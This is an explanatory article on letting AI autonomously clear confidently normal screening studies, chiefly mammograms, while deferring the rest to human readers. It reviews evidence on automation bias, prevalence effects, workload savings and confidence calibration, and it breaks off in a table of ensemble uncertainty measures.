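# Dividing medical cases between autonomous AI and human readers by the AI's confidence

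## Reading normal studies and the idea of dividing cases

Medical screening is the search for disease in people who have no symptoms. In breast screening, a woman has a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a trained reader decides from the images whether she needs further tests. Most of these readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical imaging. In other screening services, laboratory staff examine cervical smears, and trained graders examine retinal photographs of people with diabetes. In radiology, a "study" is the set of images from one examination, and most studies in a screening programme show no disease.

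This has led to a proposal to divide studies between human readers and AI systems that score images for signs of disease. The AI would issue the final result for studies it confidently scores as normal, and human readers would decide the rest. *Autonomous clearance* means that the AI's normal result is final and no human reads the study. *Deferral* means passing a case from the AI to the reader or readers who would usually decide it. A *false clearance* is a case with the target disease that the AI clears. Outside screening, the same division could apply to chest radiographs and photographs of skin lesions.

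### Who reads the studies and what they find

In England, 2.15 million women aged 45 and over had a screening mammogram in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Screening detected cancer in 19,291 of them, or 9.0 per 1,000. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a lower rate in Norway, 6.3 per 1,000 in 2024. England invites women every three years and Norway every two, so cancers in England have more time to grow to a visible size, which may explain part of the difference. Rates vary more widely in chest radiography. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of AI that sorts chest X-rays, cites reports of disease in 1% to 20% of images. It also raises the concern that long runs of normal images may make radiologists more likely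 to miss an abnormal one.

Single reading, in which one reader decides each study, is the usual practice in the United States. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each study, with a third opinion or a discussion if they disagree. In Norway, each radiologist gives each breast a score from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either radiologist gives a score of 2 or more, the study goes to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus and the programme recalled 3.2% of women. Hovda and colleagues found that readings took a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds, after they removed readings that appeared to last more than ten minutes.

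The second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had read without knowing each other's verdict. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. In this Dutch region every disagreement led to a recall. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* summarises earlier research that found a lower recall rate than with single reading when disagreements go to a consensus meeting or arbitration. Coolen and colleagues could not be sure that the first reader would have read in the same way without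 a second reader as a safety net, a caution that also applies to AI.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend double reading over single reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty. They also suggest that each reader read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year.

### The basic measures in 100,000 mammograms

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 (6 in every 1,000) have breast cancer and 99,400 do not. Two readers judge every mammogram, and the programme recalls 3,000 women for further tests, of whom 480 turn out to have cancer. The other 120 women with cancer receive a normal result. These are round numbers for illustration, close to the Dutch and Norwegian figures.

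| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of screened people who have the disease | 600 of 100,000 = 0.6% |
| Recall rate | Share of screened people whom the programme calls back for further tests | 3,000 of 100,000 = 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the readers recall | 480 of 600 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease who get a normal result | 96,880 of 99,400 = 97.5% |
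| Positive predictive value | Share of recalled people who have the disease | 480 of 3,000 = 16% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of people with a normal result who do not have the disease | 96,880 of 97,000 = 99.88% |

Most recalled women do not have cancer, both in the example and in real programmes. In England in 2023-24, screening services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677 of them, about one in four, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. Small changes in specificity greatly change the number of false alarms, because they apply to the 99,400 women without cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) cites a US evaluation with a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. In the example, that specificity would mean about 11,000 false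 alarms instead of 2,520.

The 120 missed cancers are harder to count because nobody knows about them on the day of the screen. Many appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers, and the programme had found 704 cancers, so they calculated its sensitivity as 704 out of 866, or 81%. This calculation treats every interval cancer as a miss, although some were too small to see at the time of the screen or had not yet developed. According to the literature cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer*, reviewers who know that a cancer followed can see it on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of interval cancers. The calculation also leaves out slow-growing cancers that both readers missed and the next screening round found.

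### Negative predictive value when disease is rare

Negative predictive value is the chance that a cleared person is healthy. In screening, it barely distinguishes a good autonomous system from random clearance, because it is close to 100% whatever the AI does. If a programme cleared all 100,000 women without looking at any images, 99,400 of the results would be correct, giving a negative predictive value of 99.4%. Clearing a random group of women would give the same figure on average, so even a perfect system could score only 0.6 of a percentage point higher.

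Now take an AI that clears 60% of the women without cancer and, by mistake, 10% of the women with cancer. It clears 59,640 healthy women and 60 women with cancer, 59,700 in all. The *clearance rate*, the share of all cases that the AI clears, is 59.7%, and the negative predictive value is 99.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 99.9%, even though the AI missed a tenth of all the cancers in the programme. Clearing 59,700 women at random would have missed about 358 cancers, so the AI still does far better than chance. Both facts are hard to see from the negative predictive value, which is 99.9% for the AI and 99.4% for random clearing.

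The formula shows where the problem comes from. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*:

NPV = *Sp*(1 − *p*) / [*Sp*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*)*p*]

For an AI that clears cases, *Se* is the share of diseased cases that it does not clear (90% here) and *Sp* is the share of healthy cases that it does clear (60%). When prevalence *p* is very small, the term for missed disease is close to zero, even if *Se* is poor. Prevalence also makes figures from different services hard to compare. If the same AI read chest radiographs with a disease prevalence of 20%, its negative predictive value would fall to 96%, although it would still clear one diseased case in ten. A safety claim therefore needs at least two numbers besides the negative predictive value: the clearance rate and the share of all diseased cases that the AI clears.

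### Ways of dividing the cases

In the simplest form of division, the AI clears only the studies it is confident are normal. It gives each study a score, and the service chooses a *clearance threshold*, the score or confidence level a study must meet for the AI to clear it. Human readers decide all other studies, including those the AI scores as highly suspicious.

A service can also let the AI act alone when it is confident that a study is suspicious. Taylor and colleagues describe a simulated workflow in which the AI alone handled normal studies, a radiologist read those of moderate risk, and the most suspicious went straight to recall. The two kinds of automatic decision carry different risks. A wrong recall worries a healthy woman and takes up clinic time, but it leads to further tests, where doctors can discover the error.

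*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a softer version called decision referral, which uses two thresholds. The AI clears studies that it confidently scores as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest without seeing how the AI classified them. A warning on studies that the AI confidently scored as suspicious then acts as a "safety net" in case the radiologist has passed them as normal. In a *retrospective simulation*, the researchers used stored German mammograms and radiologists' past decisions to calculate what this divided workflow would have done. The AI company Vara funded the work.

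Their result explains much of the interest in division. On mammograms from two screening sites not used to develop the AI, the AI alone was less accurate than the average single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a lower specificity. Decision referral still raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, because an AI that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can still be more accurate on the studies where its confidence is high. However, the simulation favoured the combination by assuming that the radiologist would accept every safety-net warning and by including only cancers detected at screening, which left the AI's performance on interval cancers untested.

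Other proposals reduce the number of human readers but keep at least one. An AI can sort mammograms so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, as in the Swedish MASAI trial (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*). Italian medical societies have recommended the same kind of sorting, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. An AI can also replace the second reader for every mammogram. A human still looks at each study in both arrangements, so evidence that either is safe does not show that autonomous clearance, with no human reader, is safe.

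European guidance has not endorsed autonomous clearance. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggested adding AI support to double reading, but suggested against replacing double reading with single reading supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, regard AI tools as an optional aid that the radiologist may overrule. Hovda and colleagues interpret the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but they note that "oversight" still needs to be defined, and that the definition might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

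### Reasons for dividing and the basic trade

The reason services give most often is a shortage of readers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments use AI, but among those that use it to support image interpretation, nearly three-quarters report no effect on workload. That is not surprising if a radiologist still has to read every image, whereas autonomous clearance would reduce the number of images radiologists have to read.

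How much time this would free is less clear, at least for mammograms. Hovda and colleagues calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI across Norway would save 3.3 person-years of work annually, cutting screen-reading from 9% to 4.5% of radiologists' workload at the breast centres. But examining recalled women takes much longer than reading images, so if AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI had saved. Clearing mammograms with no reader would save somewhat more for the same number of mammograms screened, since it removes both readings. Under the Norwegian assumptions of one minute per reading and 180 seven-hour working days a year, clearing 59,700 of the 100,000 mammograms in the example would free about 1.6 person-years.

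*Anchoring* occurs when seeing an AI's output sways a reader's judgement, and experiments have found that wrong output can lead readers into errors this way. In an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argue that radiologists either rely too much on AI suggestions or disregard them. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the editorial's terms for these failures, "automation bias" and "automation neglect". Rajpurkar and Topol propose separate roles instead, and one of their models gives some cases entirely to AI and others to radiologists. RSNA's example is having AI clear normal results.

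This argument supports keeping the AI's reading separate from the human's more than it supports letting the AI clear studies alone. A service could also prevent anchoring by using the AI as a second reader on every mammogram and hiding its output from the first reader, so that a human still read each study. The case for leaving studies unread by humans therefore still depends mainly on the time saved.

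Clearing cases without a reader saves that time but removes a check. When one radiologist in a double-reading programme misses a cancer, the other may catch it, as happened 82 times in the Dutch data. When the AI wrongly clears a case, no reader corrects the error. The woman receives a normal result, and unless the service checks cleared cases in some other way, the cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or at the next screen, two or three years later. Human readers would also have missed some of the 60 cancers that the AI cleared in the example. Readers with 80% sensitivity would have found 48 of them if they were no harder to see than the average cancer, but far fewer if most were cancers that readers also overlook.

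A stricter clearance threshold reduces the number of false clearances but leaves more work for the readers. An early simulation, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tested this on 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer, that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. Treating scores of 5 or below as normal reduced the reading workload by 47% but left 7% of the mammograms with cancer unread. Lowering the limit to 2 left 1% of them unread but reduced the workload by only 17%.

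## What readers see and how they perform on the cases left to them

The clearance threshold determines which studies reach human readers. The service must also decide whether those readers see the AI's output, which affects how much harm a wrong output can do. Suppose a mammogram shows a small cancer, but the AI scores it as almost normal. If the score meets the clearance threshold, the AI clears the study. No reader sees the study, so none can be misled by the score or correct it, and the woman receives a normal result.

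If a study's score falls just short of the threshold for clearing it as normal, the AI defers it to a reader. When the service hides the AI's output, the reader examines the images much as in ordinary screening, knowing only that the AI was not confident enough to clear them. When the service shows the output, the reader sees a reassuring score and may decide against a recall that the images alone would have prompted. Such anchoring is a particular danger in a divided workflow because the AI keeps the cases on which it is most reliable and leaves the harder ones to readers. If the AI acts alone only on normal studies, readers also receive those it confidently scores as suspicious, for which its output is more useful.

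Published designs differ in whether readers see the AI's output on deferred cases. CoDoC, the deferral system described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), sends these cases to the usual clinical workflow without AI output. Decision referral, which Leibig and colleagues simulated, also hides the AI's classification at first. The AITIC breast screening trial gives readers AI support on the deferred mammograms. Two experiments compare these approaches directly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested members of the public on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*.

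| Design | What the AI decides alone | What people see on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Cases, normal or suspicious, on which it is likelier to be right than the clinicians | No AI output |
| Decision referral | Mammograms it confidently scores as normal | No AI output at first, then a warning if the radiologist has passed a study that the AI confidently scored as suspicious |
| AITIC | Mammograms it scores as low risk | AI output |
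| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays (calculated policy) | X-rays on which it is confident | Usually no AI output, and the AI's probability of disease in a few cases |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking (two versions) | Statements it confidently rates as true or false | The AI's probability in one version, and only the share of deferred statements that are true in the other |

### Experiments with wrong AI output

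The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* says the clearest estimate of anchoring comes from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among readers with moderate experience and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

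The experiment compared each reader with themselves, so it is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway even specialists. But its figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic, because the AI was imaginary, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a wrong decision about recall.

A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the same effect on brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 scans, once with AI output and once without. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very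 experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish that experience protects readers fully, and in the mammography experiment it gave only partial protection. The errors here were also false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed disease.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists shared the double reading of 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They read the set without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial AI. In the second session they missed 39 cancers they had found in the first and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. False alarms fell from 124 to 53.

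Both changes brought the readers closer to the AI, which on its own had lower sensitivity and higher specificity than they did. Readers more often dropped a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as distorted or asymmetrical tissue, than when they saw calcifications, which stand out more. The session with AI always came second, so practice or memory may explain part of the difference between sessions. The fall in false alarms also shows that following an AI can help when the AI is more accurate than the reader, though this is less likely in the cases deferred to readers.

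Experiments of this kind cover a few sessions, whereas radiologists in a service may use the same AI for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some overruled half of the positive findings, while others accepted almost all of them. The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or that they had begun to check it less carefully, and rates of agreement can't show which. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

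Readers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good AI output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion".

### The case for assigning each case to the AI or to a reader

If readers make poor use of AI output, a service may do better to give each case to either the AI or a reader. The main evidence for this in radiology is the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, first released in 2023. Pranav Rajpurkar co-wrote both that study and the editorial in favour of separate roles.

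The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays drawn from 324 hospital patients. Each radiologist read X-rays with four different sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three together. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the *reference standard* (the evidence a study treats as the truth about each case) was the averaged opinion of five specialist chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

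The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's output narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. This was because the output helped them when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and made them worse when the AI was uncertain. Even where the output helped, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see it. The output therefore helped most on X-rays the AI could have cleared, and made radiologists less accurate on the kind of case the AI would leave to them.

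To explain the harm, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. The model uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that output when the finding is present divided by its probability when the finding is absent. An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the reader's own observations. The best-fitting model put *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Underweighting alone would reduce the benefit but do no harm, because a reader who moves too little in the right direction still gains.

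The harm came from double counting. Radiologists treated the AI's output as independent evidence, although both had examined the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 30%. If the AI responds to the same shadow and gives 40%, well above the usual rate of disease, the radiologist takes this as confirmation and raises the estimate, even though the output may contain nothing new. Consistent with this, when the AI's probability lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

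The chest radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas the readers studied by Dratsch and colleagues followed it far too readily. This may be because the radiologists saw a set of probabilities, while the other readers saw a single suggested category after a run of correct ones. The form of the AI's output may matter as much as its accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. They priced a human reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI decided almost every case when a miss cost less than $100. When a miss was very costly, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, they would have seen the output far more often under the best policy, so training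 might change the result.

The results for this policy are a calculation from readings that radiologists made on ordinary mixed lists, and no hospital tested the policy as part of the experiment. The calculation also treats one finding at a time and measures agreement with experts instead of confirmed disease. The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and a better one would take over more of the cases. The argument about double counting would still apply to any AI that examines the same image as the reader.

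### Whether to disclose the AI's prediction on deferred cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied disclosure in a setting where the truth is easier to establish. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading AI model at the time of the experiment in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for each statement before they answered. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability *x* and called this *V*(*x*).

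When the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Under the best policy, the AI decides wherever this probability exceeds people's accuracy, *V*(*x*). At *x* = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%, so the statement should go to a person. People did worse than the AI when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The second stage compared several policies, using new participants.

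| Who decides | AI's probability shown to people? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI on every statement | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| People on every statement | No | 68.9% |
| People on every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, people on the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people on the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than giving them all to either one. After the AI took the statements it was confident about, its probabilities on the rest were closer to 50%, which gives a person little information. Showing people those probabilities improved the result by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.44).

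In this experiment, disclosure did no harm on the deferred cases, whereas uncertain AI output made the radiologists perform worse. One possible reason is that people and the AI drew on different information about the statements, while radiologists and an imaging AI look at the same image. People's assessments of the statements were only weakly correlated with the AI's once the researchers accounted for the right answer, which leaves less room for double counting.

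The result does not settle what a screening service should show its readers. The participants were not experts, about 65% of the statements were true, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. In screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, and missing a cancer does far more harm than a false alarm. The fact-checking AI also acted alone at both ends of its scale, so people saw only middling probabilities. If a screening AI only clears normal studies, the highly suspicious ones still go to readers, and hiding the AI's output on those could discard useful information. The two experiments support hiding the output on borderline cases, at least until the reader has made a first judgement. They give less reason to withhold a strong warning after that, and the safety net in decision referral does show one at that point.

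### More disease on the readers' list

Clearance also changes the mix of cases that readers face. If the AI clears 64% of the 100,000 mammograms in the earlier example, including 2% of the 600 with cancer, the share with cancer rises from 0.6% of all mammograms to about 1.6% of those left to readers.

| | All mammograms | Cleared by the AI | Left to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 64,000 | 36,000 |
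| With cancer | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 16.3 |

After the AI clears some of the mammograms, the prevalence of cancer among those left to readers rises from one in 167 to one in 61. The factor of increase is the share of cancers that remain divided by the share of mammograms that remain, here 0.98 / 0.36, or 2.7. Clearing mammograms at random would not change the prevalence.

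If readers performed exactly as before, they would find 80% of the 588 cancers, or 470 instead of 480. At their previous false alarm rate of 2.5%, they would raise about 900 false alarms among the 35,412 healthy women on the deferred list, instead of 2,520. The false alarm estimate is optimistic because the AI has removed many of the easiest normal mammograms. The total would return to 2,520 if the false alarm rate on the deferred list reached 7.1%.

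Readers may behave differently once the AI takes some of the cases. The *prevalence effect* is a change in readers' decisions when disease becomes more or less common on their list. If long runs of normal images dull readers' attention, a list with a higher proportion of disease cases could improve detection. It could also make readers more likely to see disease that is not there.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provide some evidence of both. When radiologists originally read the same 758 mammograms in routine screening, among many more from healthy women, they recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the experiment, where half the women had cancer, the new readers working without AI recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women. The researchers believe that the new readers, whom nobody had told the proportion, gradually noticed how common cancer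 was and unintentionally became more inclined to recall women.

The new readers were also worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, so a change in readiness to recall cannot be the whole explanation. Signal detection theory separates this ability from readiness. The usual measure of the ability is *d′*, the sum of sensitivity and specificity after each is converted to units of the normal distribution. A change in readiness alone does not alter *d′*, but the published figures give a *d′* of about 2.4 for the original reading and 1.3 for the experiment without AI.

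Their working conditions may account for this. They had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms to consult, and their decisions had no consequences for patients. The comparison also favours the original radiologists, because their recalls led to some of the diagnoses that define the cancer group. Above all, a list with 50% cancer is very different from one with 1.6%. The experiment suggests a plausible direction for the effect but doesn't show how large it would be in a divided workflow.

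It would be sensible for readers to change their behaviour somewhat on deferred studies. An unclear finding that carries a 1% chance of cancer on the ordinary list carries about 2.7% on the deferred list, if the AI's decision adds information beyond the finding itself. Often it will not, because the AI may have deferred the study over that same finding. A reader who then becomes more suspicious because of the deferral is counting the same evidence twice, as the chest radiologists did. Hiding the AI's score removes only part of its influence, since readers still know that the AI deferred the study. A service could weaken this cue by mixing some cleared studies into the readers' list, but this would require extra readings.

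The fact-checking experiment indicates how strong such cues can be. Under another policy, statements were divided into three groups, and people saw only the average probability of being true for a statement's group. In the group with the lowest average, 24%, they were right 73% of the time, compared with the 61% expected from the answers of people who saw no such label. For the uncertain middle group, the expected accuracy was 64% with or without the label. The label changed people's decisions when it pointed strongly one way, but should have made hardly any difference when it indicated little more than uncertainty. No breast-screening experiment described here has isolated this effect by placing the same deferred mammograms on an ordinary list and on a deferred list.

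### Fewer readings and the time they save

Clearing 64% of mammograms removes 64% of the readings but probably a smaller share of the reading time, because normal studies tend to be quicker to read. In the Norwegian data of Hovda and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds, but a minority of long readings raised the mean to 41. If the readings that the AI removes would have averaged 25 seconds, the remaining 36% must average 69 seconds, and clearance saves 39% of the reading time. The true saving depends on how often the studies that the AI clears are also the ones people read quickly, which Hovda and colleagues did not measure. They do note that when mammograms are sorted by risk, the low-risk ones may take less time than average and the high-risk ones more.

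Reading is also only part of screening. Norwegian radiologists spent an estimated 6.5 person-years on reading in 2024, 2.9 on consensus meetings and 6.2 on examining recalled women. Cutting reading time by 39% would save about 2.5 person-years, or 16% of the 15.7 total, if the other two tasks stay the same. Those tasks might shrink a little, since some of the studies the AI clears would have caused false alarms. But an AI is unlikely to confidently score a study as normal if two radiologists would need to discuss it.

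Showing readers the AI's output has no consistent effect on their speed. In the Swedish experiment, the mean time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, but timing stopped when the reader decided whether to flag the study. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI lengthened readings from 63 to 72 seconds. The chest radiologists took 4% longer with AI, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in diagnostic speed on lung scans. The fact-checkers spent the most time on statements with a probability near 50%, and about 40% less when the AI was certain that a statement was true. If radiologists do the same, they will take longer than average on deferred cases even when they can see the AI's output.

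How cautiously readers judge examinations could affect the workload more than how fast they read. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the share of examinations going to consensus rose from 7.2% to 10%, consensus work would grow from 2.9 to 4.1 person-years, offsetting about half of the 2.5 person-years saved in the example. A fall in the recall rate from 3.2% to 2.0% would free a further 2.3 person-years, almost as much as the clearance.

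## How an AI system's confidence is measured

Any division of cases depends on the score that the AI gives each study. An image model starts from the brightness of every pixel and passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train it on studies with known outcomes, adjusting the weights in those layers until diseased studies tend to get higher results than healthy ones. The last layer produces a single number, *z*, which a standard formula converts to a score between 0 and 1:

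score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

When *z* is 0 the score is 0.5, and when *z* is −3.9 the score is 0.02.

The formula does not guarantee that a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of disease. Because cancer is rare in screening, developers often train models on collections with a much higher share of cancers. Suppose half of the training mammograms showed cancer, and 2% was the right figure for a certain appearance in that collection. In a programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, the same appearance would mean a risk of about 1 in 8,000. Scores can also err in the opposite direction. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of AI confidence in mammography, warns in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) that deep neural networks, the usual type of image model, "tend to be overconfident in their predictions". Their scores lie too close to 0 or 1, so the risk at a score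 of 0.02 can be higher than 2%.

Some products report a score instead of a probability. The AI system in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* scored 122,969 Norwegian examinations from 1 (low suspicion) to 10 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 does not mean a 20% chance of cancer. The scores can still be used to rank examinations. In a simulation that treated scores of 1 to 5 as normal, the rate of cancers detected at screening fell only from 0.61% to 0.60%, while the number of readings halved.

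### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequency of disease. Of all the studies with a score of 0.02, 2% should have the disease, and the same should hold for every other score *s*:

P(disease | score = *s*) = *s*

Suppose an AI gives only three different scores to the 100,000 mammograms in the earlier example, 600 of them with cancer.

| Score | Mammograms | Cancers implied by the score | Actual cancers | Actual rate |
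|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 120 | 0.4% |
| 0.40 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 420 | 4.2% |

The AI ranks the three groups correctly, but its scores imply 8,200 cancers when the actual number is 600. The usual measure of this mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and actual rate, weighted by group size. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and here it is 0.6 × 0.019 + 0.3 × 0.096 + 0.1 × 0.358, or about 0.076.

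Developers can recalibrate a trained model on a separate set of studies. The common method, temperature scaling, divides *z* by a constant. Dividing by 2, for example, counteracts overconfidence by turning a score of 0.02 into 0.125. Other methods also add a constant to *z*, which can correct for a training set in which disease was too common. Temperature scaling keeps the studies in the same order, so if the service moves its clearance threshold to match, the AI clears the same studies as before and makes the same mistakes. In tests on everyday photographs, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error but did not help the model choose which cases to defer.

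A well-calibrated model can still be bad at finding disease. If 0.6% of women have cancer, a model that gave every woman a score of 0.006 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which women have it. The average calibration error can also stay low when the AI clears more cancers by mistake. Suppose developers corrected the scores in the table to the actual rates, and the lowest group in the next 100,000 mammograms then contained 120 cancers instead of 60. False clearances would double, but that group would add only 0.0006 to the calibration error. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the measured error depends on how researchers group the scores and is sensitive to small test sets.

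### Low risk and certainty about the risk

Low risk scores are estimates, and some are more reliable than others. One mammogram may score 0.02 because it resembles thousands of healthy ones in the training set, while another may get the same score even though the training set contained almost nothing like it. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans, distinguishes calibration, which concerns frequencies in a group, from uncertainty about an individual prediction. That uncertainty can come from ambiguity in the image, which more training would not resolve, or from gaps in what the model has learned.

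The simplest measure of confidence is the distance between the AI's score and the threshold. With a clearance threshold of 0.05, a case scoring 0.01 counts as safer to clear than one scoring 0.04. This measure works with any product that issues a score, but it adds no information beyond the score. If the AI gives a case of cancer a score of 0.001, the measure rates the wrong clearance as especially safe.

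Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is split between disease and no disease. For a probability *p* it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy peaks at 0.693 when the AI's score, *p*, is 0.5 and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Scores of 0.02 and 0.98 have the same entropy, so a service also needs the score to know whether a confident prediction means normal or suspicious. If the scores are calibrated, entropy is also a poor measure for rare diseases, because a 4% risk of cancer has only about a quarter of the maximum entropy even though it is nearly seven times the average risk in the example.

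An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Where the training data settle the answer, the models should agree, so disagreement suggests a gap in what they have learned. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, measured disagreement among five models by *mutual information*, the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

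MI = *H*(mean of *p*₁ … *p*₅) − mean of *H*(*p*₁) … *H*(*p*₅)

Four invented mammograms show how the measures differ.

| Mammogram | Scores from five models | Mean score | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0 |
| B | Four of 0.001, one of 0.096 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| C | All 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| D, with a cancer that all five miss | All 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0 |

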